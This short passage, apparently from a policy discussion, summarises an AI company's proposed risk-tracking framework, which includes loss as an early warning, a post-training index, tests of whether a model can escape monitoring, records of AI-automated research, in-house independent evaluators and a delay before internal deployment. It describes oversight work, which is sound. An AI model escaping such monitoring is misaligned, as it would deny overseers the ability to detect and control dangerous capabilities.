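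Anthropic's alternative keeps loss as an early warning. It adds an index measured after post-training, tests of whether a model can escape monitoring, and a record of how much AI research AI does. Independent evaluators working inside the company would test the strongest unreleased models, and the company would wait some days before using a new model for capabilities research.
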